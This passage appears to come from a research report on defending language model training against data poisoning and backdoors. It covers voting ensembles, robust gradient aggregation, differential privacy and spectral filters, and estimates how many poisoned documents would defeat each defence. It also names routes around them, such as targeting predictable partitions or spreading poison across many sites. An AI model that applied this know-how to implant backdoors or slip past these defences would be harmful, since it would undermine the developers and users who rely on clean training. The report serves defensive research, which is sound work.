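The main drawback of splitting the parameters and training data among 501 models is lower quality, because no model in the group has more than 26 million parameters or learns from more than 519 million tokens. Knowledge that appears in only 100 documents could reach at most 100 of the 501 models. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, and each model has 1/501 of both, so training all 501 takes about 1/501 of the computation of the single large model. Running all 501 takes about as much computation as running one model with 13 billion parameters.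 To give every part of the data enough text for a 13-billion-parameter model, the developer would need 130 trillion tokens and 501 times the original computation.

The models are also unlikely to all agree. If 70% of them chose the most common next token and 15% chose the runner-up, a lead of 500 votes would require about 910 parts. Each part would have enough data for a model of only 14 million parameters.

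The number of parts depends on the size of the attack, not the size of the corpus. A developer with ten times as much text could still use 501 parts, each with ten times as many tokens. So if attackers need only a fixed number of documents, certification reduces model quality less as corpora grow. If they needed a fixed share of the corpus, the number of parts would have to grow with it, and the parts would never get larger.

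### Voting on text

Text complicates this because a language model chooses each token based on the ones before it. If poison changes the third token, the models no longer vote on the same fourth token. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, handle this by having all the models vote on each token before any of them continues. The certificate for a passage is then the smallest certificate among its tokens. The models can instead generate several tokens each and vote on whole phrases, which is faster, but small differences in wording split the vote.

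Many changes to a text are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many poisoned examples it would take to produce a particular harmful output. Suppose twenty models split 8, 7 and 5 between three tokens. One poisoned example can move a vote from the first token to the second, which then wins. An attacker needs six to make the group choose a fourth token that no model had chosen, because that token then has six votes and the others can be left with no more than five each.

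The defence was tested on models that choose which software tool to use for a request. The 50,000 training examples were divided into 500 parts of 100, and each part was used to fine-tune a separate copy of an open model with 1 billion parameters. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the 500 models together call a different tool, which is almost the maximum possible. The group chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

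The guarantees were much weaker for longer passages. In another test, the researchers divided a set of human preferences between pairs of answers into 20 parts and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each. With simple voting, the first token of the answer was guaranteed not to change in 94.6% of cases with one poisoned example and in 45.5% with nine. The guaranteed stretch of text averaged 6.1 tokens with one poisoned example and half a token with nine.

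All these models started from the same pretrained model, so the certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor from pretraining would be in every model, so the vote would be unanimous. Protecting against poisoned web pages requires separate pretraining, which is why the 501 models are so small.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that certificates can cover backdoors as well as attacks without triggers, if the trigger would have no effect on models trained without poison. The certificate applies to any input, including one with a trigger. But a developer who does not know the trigger cannot check in advance how large the lead would be on triggered inputs. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

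### Three parts without a certificate

A certificate must hold even if one poisoned document controls the model trained on it, but in the gibberish runs even 100 poisoned documents failed to implant the behaviour. A developer who gives up the proof might therefore get useful protection from far fewer parts.

Suppose the 260 billion tokens are split into three parts, each large enough to train a model with 4.3 billion parameters. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly, each part receives about 83, fewer than the 100 that failed at every model size. If they are assigned at random, the chance that any part receives more than 100 is about 3%. An attacker has to plant three times as many poisoned documents, or between about 300 and 750, to put as many in each part as a single model would need.

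This is an extrapolation, since the gibberish experiment did not include voting, but it stays within the range of model sizes tested. The log-odds model also suggests that dividing the poison could weaken it more than proportionally. With the settings that gave a 90% chance of the behaviour after 250 documents, the chance after 83 documents is 0.4%.

Ghitu and Wicker provide some experimental support from preference training. They poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models work a chosen name, such as Tesla, into their answers. They compared a model trained on all the data with a vote of 20 models, each trained on one of 20 parts of the data. The vote lowered the attack success rate in all 24 comparisons, in the worst case from 48.9% to 5.7%. If the poison was spread evenly, each part was still 10% poisoned but held one twentieth as many poisoned examples. We would expect this improvement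 if the number of poisoned examples matters, although voting itself and the shorter training of each model may also have contributed.

Several things could break the three-part defence:

- **A targeted part.** Only two of the three models have to be poisoned. An attacker who can predict the hash could aim every document at two parts and would need only 200 to 500. A secret key in the hash would prevent this.
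- **Disagreement between clean models.** Three models often choose three different next tokens in open-ended text. One poisoned model may then be enough to decide the outcome, depending on how the developer breaks ties.
- **An easier behaviour.** The limit of 100 comes from one backdoor and one way of training. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch to German from 50 to 90 fine-tuning examples, so 83 in each part could be enough there.
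- **Shared training afterwards.** If the developer later fine-tunes all three models on the same poisoned data, the separation no longer helps.

Assigning whole websites, instead of single documents, to parts would protect against an attacker who controls one site. All 250 documents would go into one part and affect at most one vote. The certificate would be measured in websites, and a unanimous vote of three would be certified against one added site. An attacker who can post comments on many sites could still defeat this defence.

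It may be possible to prove that changing a model's vote takes more than one poisoned example. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many false labels it would take to change the vote of each model in an ensemble, and combined those numbers into a certificate for the whole ensemble. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts gave a certificate against a median of 219 false labels, while 1,000 parts gave only 173. On MNIST, 12 parts gave 356 and 1,200 parts only 82. The older method could never certify a ten-part ensemble against more than five false labels.

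These proofs cover attackers who change labels but not images, and they are exact only for infinitely wide networks. They also rely on image features learned beforehand without labels. Pretraining text has no separate labels to corrupt, so the method does not apply to it directly. Still, the method shows that a few resistant models can be safer than many fragile ones.

### Mixing and merging models

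Some developers already train parts of a language model separately, for reasons other than poisoning. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets organisations contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation starts from the same public model and trains its own expert, a set of added layers. A router then selects which experts process each token. With seven specialised datasets, the combined system scored on average 41% higher, in relative terms, than the public model alone across 31 tasks.

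Removing an expert also removes all influence of its data, with no retraining. A developer who discovered poison in one dataset could drop the expert trained on it, which is impossible with an ordinary model. But until the poison is found, routing doesn't protect the model as a majority vote would. The router learns to send each expert text that resembles its own data, so a trigger might direct the input to the expert that learned the backdoor. Poison in the public model's data would affect the whole system.

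Branch-Train-Merge, an earlier method that Shi and colleagues used for comparison, trains copies of one starting model on different datasets and takes a weighted average of their output probabilities. If one of three equally weighted models gives a malicious token a probability of 99% and the others give it almost none, the average is about 33%. That token could still have the highest average probability if the clean models spread theirs over many alternatives. A majority vote would reject it whenever the two clean models chose the same token.

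Other methods average the models' weights into a single model, which takes much less compute to run than a group. Ghitu and Wicker cite work by Arora and colleagues (2024) that uses this kind of merging to remove backdoors, and class it among defences without a proof. Merging could work by diluting the trigger weight. In the one-weight model, if one of three models has a trigger weight of 0.92 and the others have zero, the merged weight is 0.31. Merging helps less if the poison is spread evenly through the corpus. With 83 poisoned documents in each of three parts, every model has a weight of 0.57, and so does their average.

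## Would robust averaging of gradients stop a backdoor?

Voting and merging both require several models. A developer could instead train one model and replace the average of the gradients at each training step with a more robust rule. Researchers developed such rules for distributed training, in which many computers, called workers, compute gradients on their own data and send them to a server that combines them. A Byzantine worker may send anything, through malice or a fault. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no weighted sum of the gradients tolerates even one Byzantine worker. That worker can set the sum to any value, just as one false thermometer reading could set the mean to any value.

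### Five replacements for the average

Suppose five workers send gradients with two coordinates each. Four are honest and send (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (4, 1). Their mean is (2, 2). The fifth sends (12, −18), which moves the mean of all five to (4, −2) and reverses the sign of the second coordinate. The table shows what five robust rules return for the same gradients.

| Rule | How it works | Result | Bad workers it can tolerate |
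|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | In each coordinate, drop the lowest and highest values and average the rest | (2.33, 1.67) | Fewer than half, if it drops as many values at each end as there are bad workers |
| Coordinate-wise median | Take the median of each coordinate | (2, 1) | Fewer than half |
| Geometric median | Find the point with the smallest total distance to the gradients | (1.98, 1.70) | Fewer than half |
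| Krum | Choose the gradient closest to its neighbours, ignoring as many of the farthest as there may be bad workers | (2, 3) | Fewer than half |
| Centred clipping | Start from the previous result, shorten each gradient's difference from it to a maximum length, and add the average difference | (2.10, 1.28) | Up to 10% |

For centred clipping, the example uses a previous result of (1, 1) and a maximum length of 3. The 10% limit comes from a proof in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), who thought a better analysis could raise it. One bad worker in five exceeds that limit, although the rule still works in this example.

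Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use a robustness coefficient to measure how large a rule's error can be, which a limit on the number of bad workers doesn't measure. The coefficient is the largest possible value of the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average, divided by the honest gradients' average squared distance from that average. With f bad workers out of n, no rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had shown that Krum's coefficient is at most 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), and Bareilles and colleagues lowered the 6 to 5.83.

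They also show that Krum's coefficient is still about 1 or more when only one worker in a thousand is bad, because Krum returns a single gradient without the benefit of averaging. MultiKrum, a variant that practitioners often prefer, averages several of the gradients that Krum ranks best. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

A robust average of gradients can be close to the honest average and still point the wrong way. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest workers send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two bad ones send −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1. Although the median is within the range of the honest values, a training step based on it would increase the loss.

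### One poisoned sequence in a thousand

Suppose a developer applies one of these rules to individual training sequences, as if each came from a separate worker. If each batch holds 1,000 sequences of 2,000 tokens, the largest gibberish run, at 260 billion tokens, takes 130,000 steps. If its 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly, one appears every 520 steps and makes up one of the 1,000 sequences in that batch. A median would break down only if 500 of the 1,000 were bad.

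The guarantees provide little protection against such sparse poison. Let R be the typical distance of an honest gradient from the honest average. If one gradient in 1,000 is poisoned and lies at that same distance, it moves the plain average by only R/1,000. With f = 1 and n = 1,000, the lowest possible coefficient is 1/998, which allows an error of √(1/998) × R, or about 0.032R. In the worst case, even the best rule can therefore have an error about 32 times as large as the shift this poisoned gradient causes in the plain average. The rules protect against enormous gradients, which text can't easily produce.

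The geometric median and centred clipping would barely reduce the influence of such a poisoned gradient. In many dimensions, typical gradients are nearly perpendicular to each other and about equally far from their average, so a single one also moves the geometric median by roughly R/1,000. Centred clipping shortens only gradients unusually far from its starting point.

The coordinate-wise median could do much better if the trigger had its own weight. For that weight, 999 of the 1,000 gradients would be zero, so the median would be zero and the weight would never change. This would stop the backdoor in the one-weight model, but it would also stop the model from learning anything else that it could learn from only a minority of the sequences in a batch. If triggered and ordinary text share a coordinate, and the honest values there are normally distributed with standard deviation s, one extra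 high value moves the median by about 1.25s/1,000. This is about as much as a poisoned value of ordinary size moves the mean.

These small shifts can accumulate over a run. If all the poisoned gradients point the same way, 250 shifts of R/1,000 add up to 0.25R. Random noise in the honest batches adds up to about 0.0001R along that direction, so the poison's total shift is 2,500 times as large. This calculation assumes a constant learning rate, equal noise in every direction and poisoned gradients that do not shrink as the model learns the behaviour.

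Karimireddy and colleagues proved that accumulation can defeat any rule that doesn't use a record of which worker sent what in earlier steps. For some training problems, the final loss under such a rule exceeds the minimum by at least order δσ²/μ, where δ is the share of bad workers, σ² is the variance of the gradients and μ is the lowest curvature of the loss. The bound grows without limit as μ approaches zero, and the curvature is zero along a direction that only the trigger uses. But the theorem does not strictly apply to the gibberish run, because it would require more than 50 bad workers out of 1,000 at every step.

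As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues have each worker send a running average of its gradients. Averaging cancels most of the random noise but not a steady push, which makes the push easier to detect. In their tests on images, this improved most of the aggregation rules. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) later described an attack that gets around centred clipping even with these running averages.

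The remedy also requires the same workers to be bad throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee convergence if the bad workers can change at every step. Poisoned web pages create a similar problem, because shuffling the corpus sends them to different workers at different times. A developer could keep a history for each website instead of each worker, but an attacker who posts on many sites might appear only once or twice in each history.

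### Honest workers with poisoned data

Applying these rules to individual sequences also takes much more memory or computation than plain averaging. At two bytes per number, one gradient of a 13-billion-parameter model is 26 gigabytes. A plain average needs only a running total, but comparing all 1,000 gradients in a batch means storing 26 terabytes or computing the gradients repeatedly. Krum's comparisons themselves would add only roughly 10¹⁶ operations per step, less than a tenth of the training computation. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) describes a faster rule with strong limits on its error, whose running time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data it combines.

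Developers usually avoid the storage problem by having each worker average its gradients before sending them, which hides each document's contribution. An extreme case is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that participants pretrained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant trained for 30 steps on batches of 192 sequences before sending an update, so each update combined the effects of 5,760 sequences. If someone had planted 250 poisoned documents in that corpus, only about one update in 370 would have contained any poison.

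Before averaging updates, the project had a validator test whether a sample of them reduced the loss and check that participants had trained on their assigned data. It also scaled the updates using their median length so that no participant could dominate. An honest participant who trained correctly on a poisoned document would pass all these checks, because they are designed to guard against bad participants rather than bad data.

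Other decentralised projects also focus on the workers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributors' machines trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. The system verifies each machine's software before letting it join, but a machine running the correct software would train the model on poisoned text as it would on any other text.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) covers training in which each worker holds only some of the model's layers. The workers pass intermediate results from one layer to the next, and a rule for combining gradients can't check these. SENTINEL compares them with their recent averages and flags unusual ones. In models with up to 4 billion parameters, it caught most attacks that would have seriously disrupted training, but it could miss weaker ones. The tests measured validation loss, which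 a backdoor can leave almost unchanged.

An earlier pretraining test of centred clipping has the same limitation. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) pretrained ALBERT-large, a small language model, while some workers tried to disrupt training. Some attacks sharply raised the loss, but the model recovered much faster than if training had restarted from scratch. Without attacks, the defence raised the loss by at most 1.3%.

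*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured a backdoor in a network of organisations that exchange and combine adapters, small sets of added weights. One organisation poisoned its own adapter, and its neighbours' models then refused prompts containing a trigger at average rates of 48% to 63%. In the defence, organisations that receive an adapter test it independently, without knowing the trigger, and vote on whether to reject it. This reduced the backdoor's average success rate to at most 2.2%. However, the attacker poisoned an entire adapter, which is much easier to detect than one document among 5,760 sequences.

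*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) instead relies partly on honest training to erase backdoors. The model's owner gives each training step to a randomly chosen trainer and checks about 10% of the steps. The paper analyses one case in which every honest step erases a partly formed backdoor, and another in which the attacker's progress survives until the next malicious step. Suppose a tenth of the trainers are malicious and the backdoor needs ten malicious steps. If progress survives, implanting the backdoor takes 100 steps on average. If honest steps erase it, the ten malicious steps must be consecutive, which takes about 11 billion steps on average.

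In the gibberish experiment, the backdoor formed even though long stretches of clean training separated most of the poisoned documents, which supports the less reassuring possibility. Checking training steps can catch a trainer who swaps in poisoned data, but not one who correctly processes a batch that already contained it.

### When more parameters help the attacker

Robust rules can fail even when the developer applies them to every example. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studied linear and logistic regression trained with the geometric median or with clipped gradients. If the inputs of the honest examples point in random directions, an attacker with enough poisoned examples can choose any set of parameters and make it a resting point, where training would stop if it got there. In the report's notation, with H honest examples, m poisoned ones and d parameters, Hoang's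 main condition is

d ≥ 169H²/m², or equivalently m ≥ 13H/√d.

To attack the geometric median, the attacker supplies m examples that the attacker's chosen model already fits perfectly, so their gradients at that model are zero. The geometric median of all the gradients is then zero if the honest gradients, each scaled to length 1, add up to a vector no longer than m. In many dimensions, the honest gradients point in so many directions that they largely cancel in this sum, so a fairly small number of poisoned examples can keep the median at zero.

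At 20 examples per parameter, H is 20d, so the condition becomes m ≥ 260√d. But the theorem also requires H to be at least 6,272 d ln d. For models of the sizes in the gibberish experiment, that means more than 120,000 examples per parameter, so the simple formula does not apply. An inequality in Hoang's proof still works with less data. It shows that the attacker can succeed if

m ≥ 56√(2H ln d) + 12H/√d.

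The table compares the two formulas, counting each token as an example.

| Parameters | Honest examples | Poisoned examples under the simple formula | Poisoned examples sufficient at 20 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 6.4 million | 45 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 30 million | 222 million |

With the second formula, the number grows 4.9-fold, slightly faster than √d, while the poisoned share falls from 0.37% to 0.085%. These numbers are enough for the attacker to succeed, but they are not the minimum. They are also for controlling every parameter, a much more ambitious goal than implanting a backdoor. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the finding that the gibberish backdoor needed only about 420,000 poisoned tokens.

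Hoang's experiments suggest that far fewer poisoned examples can do serious harm. In linear regression with 5,000 honest examples, two poisoned examples badly damaged models trained with a trimmed mean. But the simulated attacker set the poisoned gradients directly and made them very large, which someone writing text can't do. Hoang argues informally that the reasoning may extend to neural networks, but their gradients are unlikely to point equally in all directions.

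### Clipping with noise

Another approach is differential privacy, which was designed to limit what a trained model can reveal about any one person's data by limiting each example's effect on the model. The usual training method clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, sums the gradients and adds random noise.

The guarantee compares two datasets that differ in one example. For any set of possible models S, it requires

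P(model in S with one dataset) ≤ e^b · P(model in S with the other) + δ.

The privacy budget is usually written ε, but here it is b to avoid confusion with the contamination fraction. A smaller b gives a stronger guarantee, and δ allows a small exception. If S is the set of all models that contain a particular backdoor, the formula also limits how much one poisoned example can raise the chance of getting such a model.

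To cover m poisoned examples, we can apply the guarantee m times, a calculation known as group privacy. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this to limit how far an attacker could reduce the expected cost of missing their goal. The same reasoning limits the probability of a backdoor. If it is p₀ without poison, then with m poisoned examples it is at most

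e^(mb) p₀ + δ(e^(mb) − 1)/(e^b − 1).

Google pretrained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives a budget of b = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The table shows the highest probability of a backdoor that these figures allow.

| Poisoned sequences | If a clean run never produces the backdoor | If a clean run produces it once in a million |
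|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000001% | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 0.00004% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 0.0003% | 16% |
| 7 | 0.002% | no limit |
| 10 | 0.8% | no limit |
| 12 | 46% | no limit |
| 13 | no limit | no limit |

A gibberish document averages 1,680 tokens, so it would typically span at least two sequences. Seven such documents would be enough to make the guarantee empty, and 250 would affect at least about 500 sequences. To keep the probability of a backdoor below 10% with 500 poisoned sequences and p₀ at one in a million, b would have to be about 0.023 or less, nearly 90 times smaller than VaultGemma's. If VaultGemma's data mixture repeated a poisoned document, each copy would count separately.

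The lack of a useful guarantee doesn't prove that an attack would work. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences, and over 100,000 steps the model saw each sequence about four times on average. If C is the maximum length of a clipped gradient, 500 poisoned sequences could push the model by at most about 2,000C in one direction. The added noise came to about 194C in any one direction over the whole run. That would easily mask a single sequence, whose total push is at most about 4C, but might not mask 500 that all push the same way. The calculation does not show how large a push a backdoor needs.

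Privacy and robustness both limit how much a few examples can change the result. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023) shows that, for estimation problems with few dimensions, privacy with budget b is about as hard to achieve as robustness to log(n)/b bad examples out of n. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so at its privacy budget log(n)/b is about 12, ignoring constants. At a fixed budget, this count grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it is nearly constant. Language models have billions of dimensions, so the result does not apply to them directly.

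*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022) shows how to turn robust estimators into private ones for some problems, but notes that the result is not always the best private estimator. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) explains that a privacy guarantee must hold for any dataset, while robustness requires assumptions about the honest data, and that privacy must limit the effect of ordinary-looking examples as well as outliers. Privacy is therefore better suited to defending against poisoned text, whose gradients may look ordinary.

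VaultGemma performs substantially worse than Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without differential privacy. It correctly answered 52% of the school science questions in the ARC-Easy benchmark, compared with 71% for Gemma 3 1B. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, it scored 11% and Gemma 3 1B scored 40%. Its scores were closer to those of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, which scored 51% on ARC-Easy and 6% on TriviaQA. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma was also less accurate when writing on scientific topics, with an average factual accuracy of 39.5% compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training data.

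Actual protection can be much better than the guarantee. Ma and colleagues found that private training resisted their attacks better than the theory predicted, although attacks succeeded with enough poisoned data. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested private training on a text classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B. With b = 1, it suppressed a backdoor planted with 67 poisoned examples. Group privacy gives no useful guarantee against that many, because the factor e^67 is about 10²⁹. Private training reduced accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points at b = 1 and by 2.0 points at b = 8. The protection covered only the fine-tuning data.

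## Can robust statistics find the poisoned documents before training?

A robust average of gradients works on one batch at a time, and in the largest gibberish run a batch would rarely have held more than one poisoned document. A filter that examines the whole corpus could compare all 250 poisoned documents with one another. The 2016 work on efficient robust estimation in many dimensions produced such a filter, which looks for outliers that deviate in the same direction.

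In many dimensions, poisoned points can hide at the same distance from the mean as clean ones. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that a filter needs to find such points only if they lie in roughly the same direction, because otherwise their effects on the mean cancel out. Suppose 100,000 documents are points in 1,000 dimensions, and the clean ones have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If 1,000 poisoned documents all lie in one direction, at the typical clean distance of 31.6, they move the mean by about 0.32, but they also stretch the data along that direction. The filter works as follows:

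1. Compute the covariance matrix, from which one can read off the variance of the data in any direction.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance. In the example it is the direction of the poison, where the variance is about 10.9 instead of 1.
3. Stop if that variance is no larger than clean data would produce. Here chance alone would raise it to about 1.2.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction, and remove the points that lie implausibly far out. A cutoff of 5 removes all the poison and almost no clean documents.
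5. Go back to step 1 with the points that remain.

If a poisoned share ε moves the mean by δ, the poisoned points must lie an average of δ/ε away along the direction of the shift. This adds at least δ²/ε to the variance, so a large shift always shows up there. The filter may discard some clean points, but the basic proof requires only that at least two thirds of the discarded points are bad. A fixed cutoff may not achieve this when the clean data have heavy tails. In that case, a randomised version removes the farthest points with probabilities proportional to their squared distances.

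The method has worked on real data. The two main directions of variation in Europeans' genes roughly reproduce a map of Europe. In their paper on practical robust estimation, Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a small number of corrupted samples ruined the map and that filtering restored it. A naive version of the algorithm often removed no outliers, so they tuned the cutoffs to the data.

### Filtering what a model has learned

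In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used the filter against backdoors in image classifiers. They first trained a network on the contaminated data. They then took each image's representation, which is the list of numbers a late layer of the network computes for it. For each class, they found the direction in which the representations varied most and removed the images farthest out along it. They removed 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images and trained a new network on the rest.

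Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, to which the experiments added 250 or 500 poisoned ones. In the 16 main runs, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of triggered images before filtering and on at most 8.3% afterwards. The 8.3% was close to normal, because a network trained on clean data made the same mistake on 8.0% of those images. In the worst case the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, yet the backdoor's success rate fell from 74% to 2%. A filter can therefore succeed without finding every poisoned example, as long as too few remain to implant the behaviour.

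The same procedure failed on the raw images. Tran and colleagues suggest that a network amplifies the trigger because the trigger predicts the false label so well, and that this amplification separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. The filter therefore runs after a first round of training and before the final one. For a language model, the first round could use a small network. Training a 600-million-parameter model on all 260 billion tokens of the largest gibberish run would take about 5% of the computation needed to train the 13-billion-parameter model. It is unknown whether the small model's representations would separate the poisoned documents from the clean ones.

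*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the filter to gradients instead of representations. The researchers train a model, compute the gradient of the loss on each example, remove the examples whose gradients lie farthest out along the direction of greatest variance, and train again. They tested this on a spam classifier with 4,137 training emails, adding false emails equal to 1% of that number. The worst of 96 attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 7.3%, while the worst attacks on alternative defences raised it to between 13.4% and 20.5%.

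With 3% poison, two rounds of filtering were not always enough. Some false emails had a gradient of zero because the corrupted model already classified them as the attacker intended. They stood out only after the filter had removed other false emails and the model had changed. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% for the six attacks that two rounds had not stopped. These attacks aimed to reduce the classifier's overall accuracy. Tran and colleagues tried *Sever* and related methods on backdoors and found that they did not reliably detect the poison.

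Both filters have trouble when clean data vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the clean standard deviation is 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and 5% of the examples are poisoned and displaced by 5 along the second axis. The poison raises the variance there from 1 to about 2.2, but the first axis has a variance of 100, so the filters pick the first axis instead of the second. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) first rescales the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. The variance is then about 1 along the first axis and still 2.2 along the second, which makes the poison detectable. Rescaling by the covariance of the contaminated data would give every direction a variance of 1 and hide the poison, so SPECTRE needs a robust estimate of the clean covariance. Hayase and colleagues report that it completely removed the backdoor whenever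 one of their benchmark attacks had worked, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

Newer defences still use these ideas. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models that many participants train together, uses spectral signatures to flag suspicious examples.

### Finding 250 documents among 155 million

In all these tests poison made up at least 0.5% of the data, and in the backdoor tests of Tran and colleagues about 5% or more of a class. In the largest gibberish run it made up 1.6 per million. If σ is the standard deviation of clean documents along some direction, and the poisoned ones lie a distance Δ away along it with the same spread, the variance becomes

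σ² + ε(1−ε)Δ².

The table shows how large Δ must be to double the variance when 250 poisoned documents belong to groups of different sizes. The last column gives √(6/ε) · σ, the distance at which a theorem by Tran and colleagues guarantees that the filter can separate the poison.

| Documents in the group | Poisoned share | Distance that doubles the variance | Distance that guarantees separation |
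|---|---|---|---|
| 155 million | 0.00016% | 790σ | 1,900σ |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 63σ | 155σ |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 20σ | 49σ |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 6.4σ | 15.5σ |
| 1,000 | 25% | 2.3σ | 4.9σ |
| 250 | 100% | none | none |

If a model represents each document with 4,096 numbers and clean documents vary equally in every direction, a typical clean document lies only 64σ from the mean, far less than 790σ. Under these ideal conditions, the poison would not have to double the variance to be detected, because chance would raise the largest measured variance by only about 1%. But to add even that 1%, the poison would have to lie about 80σ from the mean, where the length of its representation would already reveal it.

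The filter's stopping rule also checks only whether the mean is accurate, while the developer wants to know whether the corpus contains poisoned documents. Poisoned documents at 64σ would move the mean of the whole corpus by about 0.0001σ, so the filter would correctly stop. But a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned documents, and they do not have to move the mean.

Rescaling the data as SPECTRE does could make the poisoned documents easier to find, because σ is the clean spread along the trigger's own direction. If that spread is a hundredth of the average, 790σ is only about eight times the average spread. In the extreme case, clean documents do not vary along that direction at all and any displacement stands out, so the same lack of variation that lets a backdoor escape dilution could also expose it. This would require the model to give a rare trigger its own direction, and the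 developer to know the clean covariance very accurately. For normally distributed data, the theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues on robust covariance needs about d²/ε² samples. With 4,096 dimensions and the poisoned share of the largest run, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ documents. The theorem guarantees more accuracy than detection needs, but 155 million documents fall far short of its requirement.

Dividing the corpus into smaller groups makes the poison easier to detect, provided it is concentrated in one of them. If the developer divided the corpus at random into 15,500 groups of 10,000 documents, most groups would contain no poison, and a single poisoned document in a group would have to lie 100σ from the mean to be detected. The developer would have to group documents by similar content or form, so that the 250 poisoned documents fall together among clean documents that otherwise resemble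 them.

Grouping documents by the trigger itself would make the group too narrow, because every document in it would be poisoned. With ε equal to 1, the term ε(1−ε) is zero, and no document stands out from the rest of the group. Once poison exceeds half of a group, a filter that removes the minority would remove the clean documents. The developer would instead have to compare the whole group with others, looking for a rare phrase that appears in many otherwise unrelated documents and is always followed by the same unusual kind of text.

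Even well-chosen groups leave two difficulties:

- **Too many dimensions for the amount of poison.** In a finite sample, the theorem of Tran and colleagues needs a number of examples of order d·log(n)/ε. Since εn is the poison count, this means that m must be at least about d·log(n). With 250 poisoned documents in a group of 10,000, and ignoring constants, d could be at most about 27. The developer would have to compress each representation to a few dozen numbers without losing the trigger. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary.
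- **Too many clean documents removed.** Tran and colleagues' procedure removes 1.5ε of every class, whether or not the class contains poison. At an assumed ε of 2.5%, applying it to all 15,500 groups would delete 5.8 million documents to catch 250. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that SPECTRE's threshold has a similar margin. Even with perfect estimates and every poisoned example caught, it removes clean examples amounting to half the assumed poisoned share. A developer could filter only the groups with excess variance, but text varies naturally, so many clean groups would have some.

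A filter that finds 90% of the poisoned documents would still raise the number an attacker must get into the corpus from about 250 to 2,500. This tenfold increase is the same for a corpus of any size if the filter maintains its detection rate. The spectral calculation suggests that maintaining that rate gets harder as the poisoned share falls.

### Is a backdoor different from an ordinary pattern?

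Many web pages contain a line announcing a PGP public key, a code used to encrypt email, followed by hundreds of random-looking characters. A language model should learn that this line predicts such characters. Statistically, the line is much like the gibberish trigger. The difference between the useful pattern and the attack is the author's purpose, which can't be determined from a covariance matrix.

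Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make this argument for images. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels, and a classifier trained on those pictures was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A dataset in which many cats wear hats is plausible, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it. Backdoors can also arise without an attacker. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, adding a tennis ball to a picture of another object can make an ordinary classifier answer "tennis ball".

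Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the clean data or the attack. A defence fails when its assumption is false. Spectral filters assume that poisoned examples separate from clean ones in the model's representation. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones.

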